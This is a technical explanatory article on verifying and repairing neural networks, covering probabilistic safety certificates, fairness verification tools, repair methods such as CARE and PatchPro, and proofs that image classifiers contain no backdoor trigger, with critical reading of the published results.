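A martingale is a sequence of random values whose expected next value equals the current one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the expected next value is never higher than the current one, the sequence is a supermartingale, and if it is never lower, a submartingale. A gambler who cannot go into debt and starts a fair game with 5 coins has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever holding 100. The same bound, the starting value divided by the target, holds for any supermartingale that never falls below zero.

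UniQQ uses this rule to bound the chance of failure. It looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from any other state. The probability that the system stays safe for ever is then at least 1 − B(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If B(s₀) is 0.05, for example, that probability is at least 95 per cent.

When no useful bound exists for unlimited time, UniQQ allows B to rise by up to c per step on average and bounds safety over T steps. Suppose the sensor in the example has an error that is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. With B(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.81x² + 0.0133, so c = 0.0133. From x = 0.2, the system avoids the unsafe region for T steps with a probability of at least

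1 − 0.04 − 0.0133T

This bound is 83 per cent for ten steps and falls to zero after 72. It is cautious, because even if every error were as large as possible and in the worst direction, x would need six steps to reach 1.

Zhi and colleagues also compute upper limits on the probability of safety, which imply a minimum probability of failure. The conditions in their technical report for the upper limit over unlimited time contradict each other. They require B to be larger at every starting state than at any unsafe state, but also to keep growing on average until the system reaches an unsafe state. The proof does not need the first condition, so it is probably a misprint.

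### Training a network as the certificate

Finding B by hand is rarely possible, so UniQQ trains a second network to serve as B. Training penalises violations of the conditions at a finite grid of states. A checker then tests the conditions at the grid points with a safety margin, which depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the dynamics, the controller and B can change. If the grid points pass, the conditions also hold at the states in between. If the check fails, the tool adds the counterexamples to the training data, refines the grid and tries again.

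Other work also trains the controller in a similar loop. *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, which East China Normal University lists among its publications, alternates between training a controller and computing a barrier certificate for a polynomial approximation of it. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller and a certificate together and uses Marabou to search for counterexamples. This second method needs no cells, but it depends on the speed of a network verifier.

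In tests on four tasks without sensor errors, UniQQ found barrier certificates for all of them. At larger errors it found none, and simulations produced failures. In two intermediate cases, simulation found no failures, but UniQQ could not find an ordinary certificate. It did find a weaker kind, which considers two steps at a time and so allows B to break the usual condition on a single step. When used for probabilities, these two-step certificates took about 25 per cent less time to compute but gave looser bounds. Computing an ordinary probability bound over an infinite time horizon took between 5 and 48 minutes.

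Zhi and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the bounds towards the failure rates seen in simulation. The penalty improved the lower bounds by 47.5 per cent on average. The bounds remain sound because the final check does not use the simulations. However, the reported figures are averages of the bounds over 10,000 random starting states, so they give little information about the worst one.

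### Bounding the reward

Sensor errors can also make a controller slow or wasteful without making it unsafe. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bounds a controller's expected total reward. The method looks for a function h that, at every state before the end of the task, is at least the reward for the current step plus the expected value of h at the next state. If h is zero at the end, the expected total reward from the initial state s₀ is at most h(s₀). Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound.

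Suppose a controller loses one point per step and has an even chance of finishing at each step. Setting h to −2 before the end and 0 at the end satisfies both inequalities, since −1 + ½(−2) + ½(0) = −2. The expected total is therefore exactly −2.

Cells make the expected value easier to compute. Suppose x = 0.7 and the sensor error is equally likely to be any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The observed value falls in the cell [0.5, 0.75] with probability 0.75 and in the next cell up with probability 0.25. If the network returns −1 in the lower cell and −2 in the upper one, the expected value of h is exactly 0.75h(0.6) + 0.25h(0.5). For an ordinary controller, the tool has to bound this average with interval arithmetic.

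In eight comparisons on two tasks, using cells cut the total time by 3 to 35 per cent. The certified bounds enclosed the simulated rewards. The theory assumes that the controller's action changes gradually with the state, but the action of a controller trained on cells can jump at their edges, so the assumption does not cover such controllers. The gap looks repairable, because random sensor errors smooth out these jumps on average.

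### Dimension, reward and the model of the dynamics

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten intervals per variable, two variables give 100 cells, six give a million, and twelve give a trillion. Dividing the state space into cells is therefore far from feasible for a controller that takes a camera image as its state.

Both tools reduce the problem by visiting only the cells that the system can reach from its starting states. This helps most when the starting set is small, as in BBReach's tests. In one four-variable task, the starting box was at most 0.03 wide in each direction, while the cells were 0.2 wide. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reachable boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Certificates have the same problem, because the checker has to cover the state space with a grid. In the reward study, checking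 took 409 to 918 seconds for the four-variable task and 41 to 280 seconds for a two-variable task.

Larger cells reduce the number of cells but can also lower reward, because the network cannot react to differences within a cell. Reward fell only slightly in the experiments, but these used classic tasks with few variables, where a fairly fine grid is practical. Trainify adds cells only when a property fails, so it will not refine a grid that is safe but lowers reward unless the user states the performance requirement as a property. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival method that also verifies during training, reports that its method needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks. The paper also says that Trainify was expected to verify faster, because it treats the network as a black box.

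The most serious limit is that every proof relies on a model of the dynamics. Trainify and BBReach assume that the equations of motion are known. If an action of −1 moves the state by 0.08 instead of 0.1, the cell [0.5, 0.75] moves to [0.42, 0.67], which is partly outside the computed set [0.4, 0.65], so the proof no longer applies to the real system. A user could guard against this by computing the next set for a range of possible movements, but the sets would be larger.

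UniQQ does not remove this limit, because its random errors affect only the sensor readings and the dynamics remain exact. Like PROVERO's guarantee, its probabilities hold only for an assumed distribution of errors, not against an attacker who chooses them.

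## Verifying fairness

Proving that a loan-approval network treats groups fairly requires a model of the people who apply. Group fairness compares how often the network accepts members of different groups, and those rates depend on who applies. Individual fairness compares the decisions for two people who differ only in a protected feature such as gender, race or age, so it needs no model of the population.

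### Two definitions that can disagree

Researchers in Singapore and Beijing define group fairness as a limit on differences in rates. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, write P(l | f) for the probability that the network gives label l to a person whose protected feature has the value f. The network is fair with tolerance ξ if, for every label l and every two values f and g,

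|P(l | f) − P(l | g)| ≤ ξ

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, consider a network fair if the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate is at least γ times the advantaged group's. A common choice for γ is 0.8.

Individual fairness requires a network to give the same label to any two inputs that differ only in protected features. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) also describes a relaxed version in which the other features may differ slightly, since a difference of a few years in age, for example, should not change a decision.

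Neither notion implies the other. Suppose a lender's network ignores gender and accepts everyone above a certain income, which 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women exceed. The network is individually fair, but its acceptance rates for men and women differ. Now suppose that half of the men and half of the women have savings, and another network accepts men with savings and women without. It accepts half of each group, yet every applicant would get the opposite decision if only their gender changed.

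The lender's rates differ by 0.15 and have the ratio 0.75. The same network therefore passes with a tolerance of 0.15 and fails with 0.10, and it passes with a ratio limit of 0.7 and fails with 0.8. The two measures can also contradict each other:

| Acceptance rates | Difference | Limit 0.10 | Ratio | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.15 | fails | 0.75 | fails |
| 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.15 | fails | 0.84 | passes |
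| 0.06 and 0.03 | 0.03 | passes | 0.50 | fails |

### Learning a Markov chain from the network

Bing Sun and Jun Sun of Singapore Management University, Ting Dai of Huawei Singapore and Lijun Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built their group-fairness verifier on SOCRATES. It replaces the network with a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. The method has five steps:

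1. The user chooses the states. There must be a start state, one state for each value of the protected feature and one for each prediction. The user may add states for other features or for hidden neurons, with their values grouped into clusters.
2. The tool draws random inputs, runs the network on them and records each run as a trace, such as start, female, income above $50,000.
3. It estimates the probability of each move from its frequency, and keeps sampling until every state has enough visits.
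4. A probabilistic model checker computes P(l | f) as the probability of reaching l from f. The tool compares the largest difference with the tolerance.
5. If the network fails, the tool looks for the features or neurons responsible.

The rule for "enough visits" comes from earlier work on learning Markov chains. Let m be the number of states, and p the estimated probability of a move out of the state, taking the move whose probability is furthest from ½. To keep the error in the estimates below ε, except with probability δ, each state needs at least

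(2/ε²) × ln(2m/δ) × [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²]

visits. A difference combines two estimates, so its error can be twice as large. Sun and colleagues chose ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, which should make each difference accurate to 0.01 with 90 per cent confidence. The tool compares the estimate itself with the tolerance, without adding the error, so a pass at 0.10 means at most that the true difference is below 0.11 with that confidence. Like PROVERO's, the guarantee is statistical and holds for the distribution that supplied the inputs.

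The published sample sizes do not fit the rule. For gender in the census data, the chain has five states and the estimated rates are 0.8483 for women and 0.8796 for men. The rule requires about 55,500 sampled women and about 111,000 traces in all, but Sun and colleagues report 2,850. That number would fit an error of about 0.03 per estimate instead of 0.005, and it puts the estimated difference within 0.01 of the true one only a little more than half the time. The verdict still holds, because an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.06, below the tolerance of 0.10.

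Adding hidden neurons as states creates a different problem, because a Markov chain keeps no record of how it reached a state. Suppose a network accepts 90 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women, and one hidden state covers everybody. The chain leads both men and women into that state and then to acceptance with probability 0.5, so it shows no difference. More samples would not help, since the error bound assumes that the network's behaviour is a Markov chain over the chosen states. The main experiments avoid the problem because their chains contain only the protected feature and the predictions, but such a chain only counts acceptances in each group. Sun and colleagues justify the chain by its other uses, such as analysing recurrent networks and finding the cause of an unfair verdict.

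### Finding the cause

To find the cause, the tool gives each feature or neuron a sensitivity score. For each cluster of the feature's or neuron's values, the tool multiplies three numbers: the probability of reaching the cluster from the start, the probability of reaching the label from the cluster, and the largest difference between any two groups' probabilities of reaching the cluster. It then adds up these products to get the score.

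Suppose that 70 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have savings, and that a network accepts 75 per cent of people with savings and 25 per cent of those without. This gives the rates 0.60 and 0.45 again. With equal numbers of men and women, 55 per cent of all applicants have savings, and the score for savings is

0.55 × 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16

A neuron that responds equally often to men and women scores zero. The tool then repairs the network by adjusting the weights of the highest-scoring neurons.

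In the census example, Sun and colleagues found capital gain to be the most sensitive feature. But by default their sampling draws each feature independently and uniformly, so men and women have the same distribution of capital gains, and the gap in the formula should be zero apart from chance. Unless the analysis used other inputs, the ranking of the input features may be noise. The scores of hidden neurons don't have this problem, because gender affects those neurons' values.

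### Verdicts and times

The researchers trained a six-layer feed-forward network on each of three tables of personal data: census records with 13 features, German credit records with 20 and bank marketing records with 17. A fourth network, a recurrent one with eight memory cells, classifies online comments as toxic or not. The tolerance was 0.10.

| Data | Protected feature | Traces | Largest difference | Verdict | Time |
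|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | race | 12,500 | 0.0588 | pass | 4.1 s |
| Census | age | 23,500 | 0.0498 | pass | 6.3 s |
| Census | gender | 2,850 | 0.0313 | pass | 1.0 s |
| Credit | age | 22,750 | 0.1683 | fail | 6.7 s |
| Credit | gender | 2,850 | 0.0274 | pass | 1.0 s |
| Bank | age | 27,200 | 0.0156 | pass | 6.3 s |
| Comments | religion | 35,250 | 0.0756 | pass | 29.6 min |
| Comments | race | 30,550 | 0.0007 | pass | 27.3 min |

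The credit network had an accuracy of 100 per cent, which suggests that the researchers tested it on the same 1,000 records they used to train it.

For the comments network, the size of the disparity depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In an illustrative chain for race, the probability of the label "toxic" is 0.0362 for comments that mention Black people and 0.0112 for the group "others". The difference of 0.025 is far below the tolerance, but the ratio is 0.31. The results table gives a much smaller difference for race, apparently because it uses a different grouping.

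Sun and colleagues also ran two older tools. FairSquare, which gives deterministic proofs, timed out at 900 seconds on all six feed-forward network problems. VeriFair, which relies on sampling, passed all six but took 62 times as long on average as the Markov chain tool, mostly because of one problem that took 245 seconds. The researchers left VeriFair's other settings at their defaults, so it may not have offered the same confidence as the Markov chain tool.

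In this comparison, the credit network passed for age, although it had failed before. The older tools compare only two groups, so the researchers merged the eight age groups into two and raised the tolerance to 0.15. Merging averages out the extremes, so a network that failed can pass without being changed.

### Searching for pairs

Another line of work looks for violations of individual fairness without trying to prove their absence. *White-box Fairness Testing through Adversarial Sampling* (2020), by researchers at Zhejiang University, Singapore Management University, the National University of Singapore and Huawei, presented a tool called ADF. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended it to text.

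ADF starts from a real record and tries every value of the protected feature. If the label never changes, it picks the altered copy whose output differs most from the original's and computes the gradients for both records. If the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected feature, it changes that feature by one unit in that direction in both records, then checks again. Once it has a pair with different labels, it searches nearby for more pairs by changing the features that affect the output least, because the two labels should then stay different.

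In the paper's census example, one such step changed five features, including weekly working hours from 40 to 41. The network's prediction for the resulting person then depended on gender. The step also changed the native-country code from 100, which stands for a missing value, to 39. ADF treats category codes as numbers, so some of the people it generates may be unlikely to exist.

In tests on 22 benchmarks from five datasets, ADF generated on average about 25 times as many discriminating inputs on tabular data as the earlier tool AEQUITAS. Each discriminating input, paired with one that differs only in protected attributes, is a real counterexample to fairness that anyone can check by running the network on both.

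*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which comes closer to a proof by exploring the network's paths with an SMT solver. A search that finds no violation proves fairness only if the encoding is exact and the tool has explored every path.

### Deterministic proofs

For one person and a protected feature with few values, fairness can be checked without a verifier by running the network once for each value. The problem becomes hard when the claim covers every possible person or when other features may also vary. A solver then has to consider two copies of the network that share the unprotected inputs, which doubles the number of ReLUs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) argues that local robustness methods are insufficient because fairness requires comparing two inputs, and uses SMT and mixed-integer programming instead.

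*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) used an SMT solver on 25 networks, with pruning to make the problem smaller, to either prove individual fairness or return a counterexample. *DeepGemini*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, verifies the same property. Their team includes researchers at Hunan Normal University in China. *NNV3* (2026) verifies fairness only for inputs close to one person's data at a time. On census data, it proved fairness for 87 to 89 per cent of the people tested when only the protected feature changed, in under 0.8 seconds each. The share fell as the other features were allowed to vary more.

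Deterministic proofs of group fairness must add up probabilities. Boetius and colleagues at the University of Konstanz built a tool called PV that does this by branch and bound on boxes of inputs. PV adds a box's probability to a lower bound on the acceptance rate if the network accepts everyone in the box, and subtracts it from an upper bound if the network rejects everyone.

For the lender, PV might first find that the rate for women is between 0.40 and 0.50 and the rate for men is between 0.58 and 0.62. The ratio is then between 0.40/0.62 ≈ 0.65 and 0.50/0.58 ≈ 0.86, so it could be above or below a limit of 0.8. After more cuts, the rates may lie in [0.44, 0.46] and [0.59, 0.61]. The ratio is now at most 0.78, which proves that the network fails to meet the limit. The bounds always hold for the assumed distribution, so the result needs no confidence level.

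Boetius and colleagues presented PV at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. On FairSquare's own benchmark, with two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons, PV had a median time of 4 seconds on the problems both tools solved, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare. On a harder benchmark, with American census data and networks with ten hidden neurons, PV took less than 30 minutes with up to seven input variables and more than an hour with eight. Network size hardly mattered, as PV could also handle 10,000 neurons with only four input variables.

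| Tool | Notion | Result | Largest tests described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | group | estimate with stated confidence | 20 features, or 8 recurrent cells |
| PV | group | proof | 7 variables within the time limit |
| Fairify | individual | proof or counterexample | 25 networks |
| ADF | individual | counterexamples only | 22 benchmarks |

### Which notion to verify

Boetius and colleagues object that a developer can trivially satisfy strict individual fairness by withholding the protected feature from the network. The lender in the first example did this, and women still had a lower acceptance rate because fewer of them reached the income threshold. The objection is sound against anyone who treats a proof of individual fairness as proof that the groups fare equally. But equal acceptance rates do not protect individuals either, as in the example of the network that accepts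 men with savings and women without them.

The two requirements can conflict, so verifying both would not settle the dispute. To equalise its acceptance rates while still deciding by income, the lender would need a lower income threshold for women, and then a man and a woman with the same income could get different decisions. The dispute is about whether a difference in income justifies a difference in acceptance rates, which verification cannot determine.

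### Where the population comes from

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, treats individual fairness as an ordinary verification problem but notes that group fairness is usually defined over a distribution of inputs, not a fixed test set. The choice of distribution can change whether a network passes. Sun and colleagues sample uniformly unless the user supplies the real distribution. Uniform sampling makes each feature independent of gender, so the same share of men and women exceeds the lender's income threshold and the network passes with a difference of zero. The gap of 0.15 in the real population comes entirely from the link between gender and income.

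Under independent sampling, the two rates can differ only if changing the protected feature alone changes some decisions. The difference of 0.0313 for gender in the census data therefore means that, apart from sampling error, at least 3 in 100 sampled people would get a different prediction if only their gender changed. The network passes the group fairness test even though it is not individually fair.

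Uniform sampling also produces unusual people, such as many who work 90 hours a week. The census network put 85 per cent of sampled women and 88 per cent of sampled men in class 1, which seems to mean an income above $50,000. Only about a quarter of the people in the real data earn that much.

For their census benchmark, Boetius and colleagues fitted the data with a Bayesian network, which can represent links between features. This is a better basis for group fairness, but PV's proof does not cover errors in the fitted model, and a lender's applicants may not resemble the census population. A lender could instead compute the rates from its own records, much as the fairness metrics in Singapore's AI Verify toolkit do for a test set, but the result would apply only to those records.

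### Small networks and deployed systems

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that results on four datasets may not carry over to others. Like much of this literature, they use census data from 1996, which *NNV3* still used in 2026. A lender's final decision may also depend on factors that a proof about the network doesn't cover, such as a cut-off score that someone changes later or an employee who reviews the result.

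The small size of the networks matters less for tabular data. Boetius and colleagues found that larger networks brought no benefit on their four-variable task, so a small network may be enough for such a task. The number of features is the greater obstacle to proving group fairness. PV ran out of time at eight variables, and the German credit records have 20. For a network with that many inputs, the available group-fairness results are estimates, and their value depends on how closely the sampled people resemble the applicants.

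## Repairing a network without retraining it

When a verifier or a test has shown that a network breaks a property, repair means changing as little of the trained network as possible so that the property holds and the accuracy stays the same. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines the size of a change as the share of inputs on which the old and new networks disagree. In practice it compares the two accuracies, which is easier but can hide changes. If the old network errs on a tenth of the inputs and the new one on a different tenth, their accuracies are equal although they disagree on a fifth of the inputs.

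Retraining continues the original training with extra examples. It adjusts all the weights, needs data that the owner may no longer have, and can introduce new faults. Adversarial training uses inputs that an attack has found to improve general robustness, whereas repair targets one known fault.

The approach comes from debugging. A programmer first locates the statements that cause a failure, a step called fault localisation, and then changes them. Programmers can trace which statements could have caused a wrong value, but every neuron in a network may contribute a little to a wrong decision, so it is difficult to choose which ones to change.

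### How CARE finds and changes neurons

Sun and colleagues, at Singapore Management University and Huawei Singapore, built a repair tool called CARE on top of SOCRATES. It works in four steps:

1. It checks the property and stops if the property holds.
2. For each hidden neuron, it holds the neuron's output at a fixed value β, runs sampled inputs through the network, and averages a measure y of the misbehaviour.
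3. It ranks the neurons by this average and selects the top 10 per cent.
4. It searches for new weights for the selected neurons.

The second step treats the network as a causal model, in which each variable is a function of the variables that influence it. A feedforward network has this form, since each neuron is a function of the layer before it. The average causal effect of an on-off variable x on y is the average of y when someone sets x to 1, minus the average when someone sets x to 0.

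Suppose a network has one input, which is 1 if an image contains an attacker's trigger and 0 otherwise, with equal chance. Two hidden neurons, a and b, both copy this input, and the score of the attacker's chosen class is y = 3a + b. Observation cannot separate the two neurons, because y is 4 whenever either of them is on and 0 whenever either is off. Intervention can:

- With a set to 1, the average of y is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. With a set to 0, it is 0.5. The effect of a is 3.
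- With b set to 1, the average is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. With b set to 0, it is 1.5. The effect of b is 1.

A repair should therefore start with a.

For the search, CARE uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves 20 candidate sets of weights, called particles, through the space of possible weights. Each particle keeps some of its previous direction and is also drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point any particle has found. The best point is the one with the lowest value of

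(1 − α) × violation rate + α × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose a change cuts the violation rate from 10 per cent to zero but lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. With α = 0.8 the total rises by 0.004 and the search rejects the change, but with α = 0.2 the total falls by 0.074 and the search accepts it. The search ends when the property holds, after ten steps without improvement, or after 100 steps.

The paper places every particle at the original weights with zero velocity. Under the printed update rule, the particles would never move, because each would already be at both its own best position and the swarm's best position. The program presumably spreads them out a little.

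### Results

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method on a census network whose rate of favourable predictions differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men. CARE took two minutes to rank the neurons and selected 13 of them. The search reduced the difference to 0.70 points, and accuracy fell from 88 to 86 per cent.

The next table covers all six fairness problems and two of the three networks with a planted trigger, or backdoor. The fault is measured as the largest difference between groups for fairness and as the attack's success rate for backdoors.

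| Network | Fault | Fault before | Fault after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 88% | 85% |
| Census | age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 88% | 86% |
| Census | gender | 1.30% | 0.70% | 88% | 86% |
| Credit | age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit | gender | 5.24% | 3.74% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank | age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 92% | 91% |
| Traffic signs | backdoor | 98.1% | 0% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
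| Clothing | backdoor | 99.8% | 0.07% | 91.4% | 92.0% |

The paper reports that CARE repaired every network, but three of the six differences are still above the paper's own fairness limit of 1 per cent.

The researchers planted a backdoor triggered by a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. They assumed that the defender did not know the trigger, so they reconstructed one with an existing technique and measured the backdoor's success rate with that reconstruction. Because the reconstructed trigger does not look exactly like the original, the backdoor figures do not directly show that the white square stopped working.

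To improve safety, the researchers repaired three of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and tested each on 10,000 inputs that had violated its property. The violation rate fell from 100 per cent to 0.65, 0 and 0.01 per cent. None of 10,000 inputs that had satisfied the property violated it after the repair. The networks may still have given different advice on these inputs, since an advisory can change without breaking the property.

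### Does the causal ranking help?

Sun and colleagues repeated the repairs with neurons chosen in other ways. The averages below come from their results for individual networks. The search over all weights had the same time limit as CARE.

| Weights adjusted | Fairness gain | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Fall in backdoor success | Fall in safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | 99.8% |
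| Chosen by gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Chosen at random | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

CARE's choice was clearly better for backdoors and safety. For fairness, it preserved accuracy but reduced unfairness the least. Some of the alternatives' larger reductions are probably worthless, though. On the census network, the three alternatives removed nearly all the difference between races but left accuracy at 74 to 76 per cent. A network that always predicts a low income would be about as accurate and would also treat every group alike.

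### What an intervention on a neuron means

Causal claims are usually hard to establish because a hidden factor may influence both the supposed cause and the effect. In a study of a medicine, for example, age may affect both who takes it and who recovers. This problem doesn't arise in a neural network, because anyone with the weights can set a neuron to any value and compute the result. The only uncertainty comes from sampling the inputs.

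The result still depends on the value at which the neuron is held. CARE's formula is the average of y with the neuron held at β, with no second average subtracted, and the definition does not specify β. In the example above, β = 1 gives 3.5 for a and 2.5 for b, so a ranks first, but β = 0 gives 0.5 and 1.5, so b ranks first. Holding a neuron at an arbitrary value can also create combinations of hidden values that no real input produces.

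Gradients describe interventions too, although the paper contrasts them with its own method by saying they measure statistical correlation. A gradient is the effect of a very small change to one neuron while the rest of its layer stays fixed. In the example, the gradients are 3 and 1, the same as the causal effects. The two methods differ when the network is nonlinear, because CARE makes a large change and averages over many inputs.

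The fairness version has a more serious problem. Its measure y is the difference between the scores of two people who differ only in, say, gender. Suppose neuron a carries gender and contributes 3 to the score, while neuron b carries savings. Holding a at the same value for both people removes the difference, so y = 0, but holding b leaves y = 3. Read literally, the formula gives the larger value to b, the harmless neuron, and CARE selects the neurons with the largest values. Subtracting each result from the untouched network's y would correct the order. The program may do something like this, but the printed definition doesn't include the subtraction.

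Testing one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that substitute for each other. Suppose the trigger switches on both a and b, and the score is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if either neuron is on and 0 if both are off. On an image with the trigger, switching off either neuron alone doesn't change the score, although together they cause the entire attack. CARE adjusts its selected neurons jointly, but this helps only if its ranking has selected both a and b.

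CARE finds a neuron to repair by holding its output constant and measuring the effect, but it repairs the neuron by changing its weights, after which the output still varies with the input. A large effect therefore makes the neuron a reasonable candidate, but CARE still has to search for new weights to establish whether they can remove the fault.

CARE tests a repair on sampled inputs but does not prove that it succeeded. The definitions allow this because they require only that the violation rate stay below a limit. For an aircraft property that must hold for every input, a violation rate of 0.65 per cent means that about 65 of the 10,000 test inputs are still counterexamples.

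### Imitating inputs that behave well

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents BIRDNN, a tool from the National University of Defense Technology and the Institute of Software in Beijing. Its method involves no causal claim but did at least as well on the same three aircraft networks. BIRDNN compares each neuron's values on inputs that violate the property with its values on inputs that satisfy it. It selects the neurons with the largest differences as candidates, then uses particle swarm optimization to adjust the weights of ten of them.

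This method observes neurons without intervening on them. In the first example, a and b would tie, because both change by 1 between images with and without the trigger. Yet BIRDNN removed every sampled violation in all three networks, while CARE left a few in two of them. BIRDNN chose the neurons in less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 36 to 41 for CARE, and finished the whole repair in about 16 seconds, compared with 198 to 370.

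Liang and colleagues also tried repairing one network by changing only one layer at a time. Repairs to five of the six layers each removed all the violations, and the repair to the other removed 99.96 per cent. A software bug is usually in a particular place, but this network could be repaired in almost any layer, so the selected neurons are better understood as places where a repair is possible than as the source of the fault.

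A second version of BIRDNN does retrain the network. It gives each violating input a new target, the average output of its nearest neighbours that satisfy the property. If that average breaks the property, it uses the closest neighbour's output instead. On the hardest of the three networks, repair took 175 seconds, whereas Veritex, a tool that computes the exact set of unsafe outputs, took more than three hours.

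The guarantee is weaker than a proof. Suppose 90 per cent of the inputs in a region behaved well before the repair, 1 per cent of those now fail, and the repair fixed the 10 per cent that had failed. Liang and colleagues' formula then gives 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.991. They describe this as the probability that the repaired network satisfies the property, but it is the share of inputs that do. The other 0.9 per cent fail, so the network does not satisfy a property that must hold for every input in the region.

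### Patches with a proof for a whole region

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a tool from a team led by the Institute of Software that aims for provable repairs. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network, called a patch, for each image that needs repair. If an input lies within the permitted distance of that image, the repaired network adds the patch's output to the original scores.

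PatchPro trains each patch with the verifier DeepPoly, which computes an upper bound on how far each wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the region. The training loss is the sum of the positive bounds, so a loss of zero proves local robustness. If the bounds remain too loose, PatchPro splits the region in two and continues.

For example, in the small network from the first section, DeepPoly's upper bound on y₁ − y₂ was 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. A patch that adds 0.6 to y₂ lowers the bound to −0.1, and the proof succeeds.

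A patch can always succeed in this way, because adding a large enough constant to the correct class's score outweighs any finite bound. In effect, the network stores the image and returns its label for everything nearby, so a perfect success rate is less surprising than it sounds. The proof covers only one patch at a time, so it may not hold where the regions of two images overlap and both patches are active.

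On digit classifiers, PatchPro repaired every attacked image, up to 1,000 per network, without losing accuracy. CARE repaired between 0 and 18 per cent, which suggests that changing a few neurons works poorly against adversarial examples. TRADES, an adversarial training method, often reduced accuracy, in some cases by 87 points. Judging by its running times, it seems to have trained only on the attacked images, far fewer than adversarial training normally uses.

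Chi and colleagues also repaired 35 aircraft networks that violated one safety property. They compared PatchPro with CARE, with PRDNN, which uses linear programming to change one layer, and with ART, which trains against bounds from abstract interpretation.

| Tool | Known counterexamples fixed | New counterexamples fixed | Decisions changed on other inputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 95.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% | 20 s |
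| PRDNN | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4 s |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 17 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 21 s |

The third column of figures counts every changed decision, unlike the safety test in the CARE paper. PatchPro scores zero because its patch is inactive outside the region the property covers. Each patch was as large as the original network, so the repair doubled the number of weights.

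In their abstract, Chi and colleagues claim provable repair in all cases on several high-dimensional datasets, but the proofs do not extend to the larger image classifiers. For these, PatchPro attaches the patch near the end of the network and estimates the region at that point from attacked samples. They state that this estimate is not sound, so the repair has no guarantee.

Chi and colleagues' results on images without a patch of their own also depend on having the clean image. PatchPro picks the patches trained for the class that the original network predicts for the clean image, then keeps them for every altered copy. On one colour-photograph classifier, 93.4 per cent of test images withstood attack in every setting. This is exactly the network's original accuracy, as one would expect if the patches just reinforce the clean image's label. A deployed system may receive only the altered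 copy, whose predicted class is already wrong, and would then choose the wrong patches. Chi and colleagues propose a separate detector for altered inputs, so the defence depends on how well that detector works.

### Proving that no backdoor exists

CARE tests a repaired network against one reconstructed trigger. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022), from Singapore Management University, presents a stronger check that covers every trigger of a given size. Pham and Sun ask whether any patch of that size, placed at the same position in every image, can make the network assign images to a chosen class with a success rate of at least θ.

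The method's main step takes a small set of images and one patch position. It treats the patch's pixels as unknowns, keeps all other pixels fixed, and uses DeepPoly to derive the conditions under which the network would assign each image the attacker's class. A solver then looks for pixel values that meet the conditions for all the images together. Suppose the patch is one pixel, and one image changes class only if the pixel is above 0.6 and another only if it is below 0.4. An attacker can change the class of either image, but not both with the same patch. If the solver finds no solution at any position, this proves that no patch can give every image in the set the attacker's class.

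A statistical step extends this result to a success rate. If some patch had a success rate of 90 per cent, it would fool the network on all five images in a random set with a probability of at least 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so at most 41 per cent of such sets could pass the check. The tool keeps drawing sets until it has enough evidence that the true share of passing sets is higher. With error rates of 1 per cent, this takes at least 95 sets. The conclusion about the success rate is therefore statistical, although the proof for each set is deterministic.

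If each set held only one image, almost no set would pass, because the network is usually easy to fool on a single image. Larger sets pass more easily, but each takes longer to check and the test needs more sets.

Pham and Sun checked 51 digit classifiers for 3-by-3-pixel patches that cause images to be classified as a target class, covering all ten classes. They used the first 100 test images, leaving out those that were misclassified or already in the target class. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no patch works on every remaining image. A patch that works on all but one could still exist.

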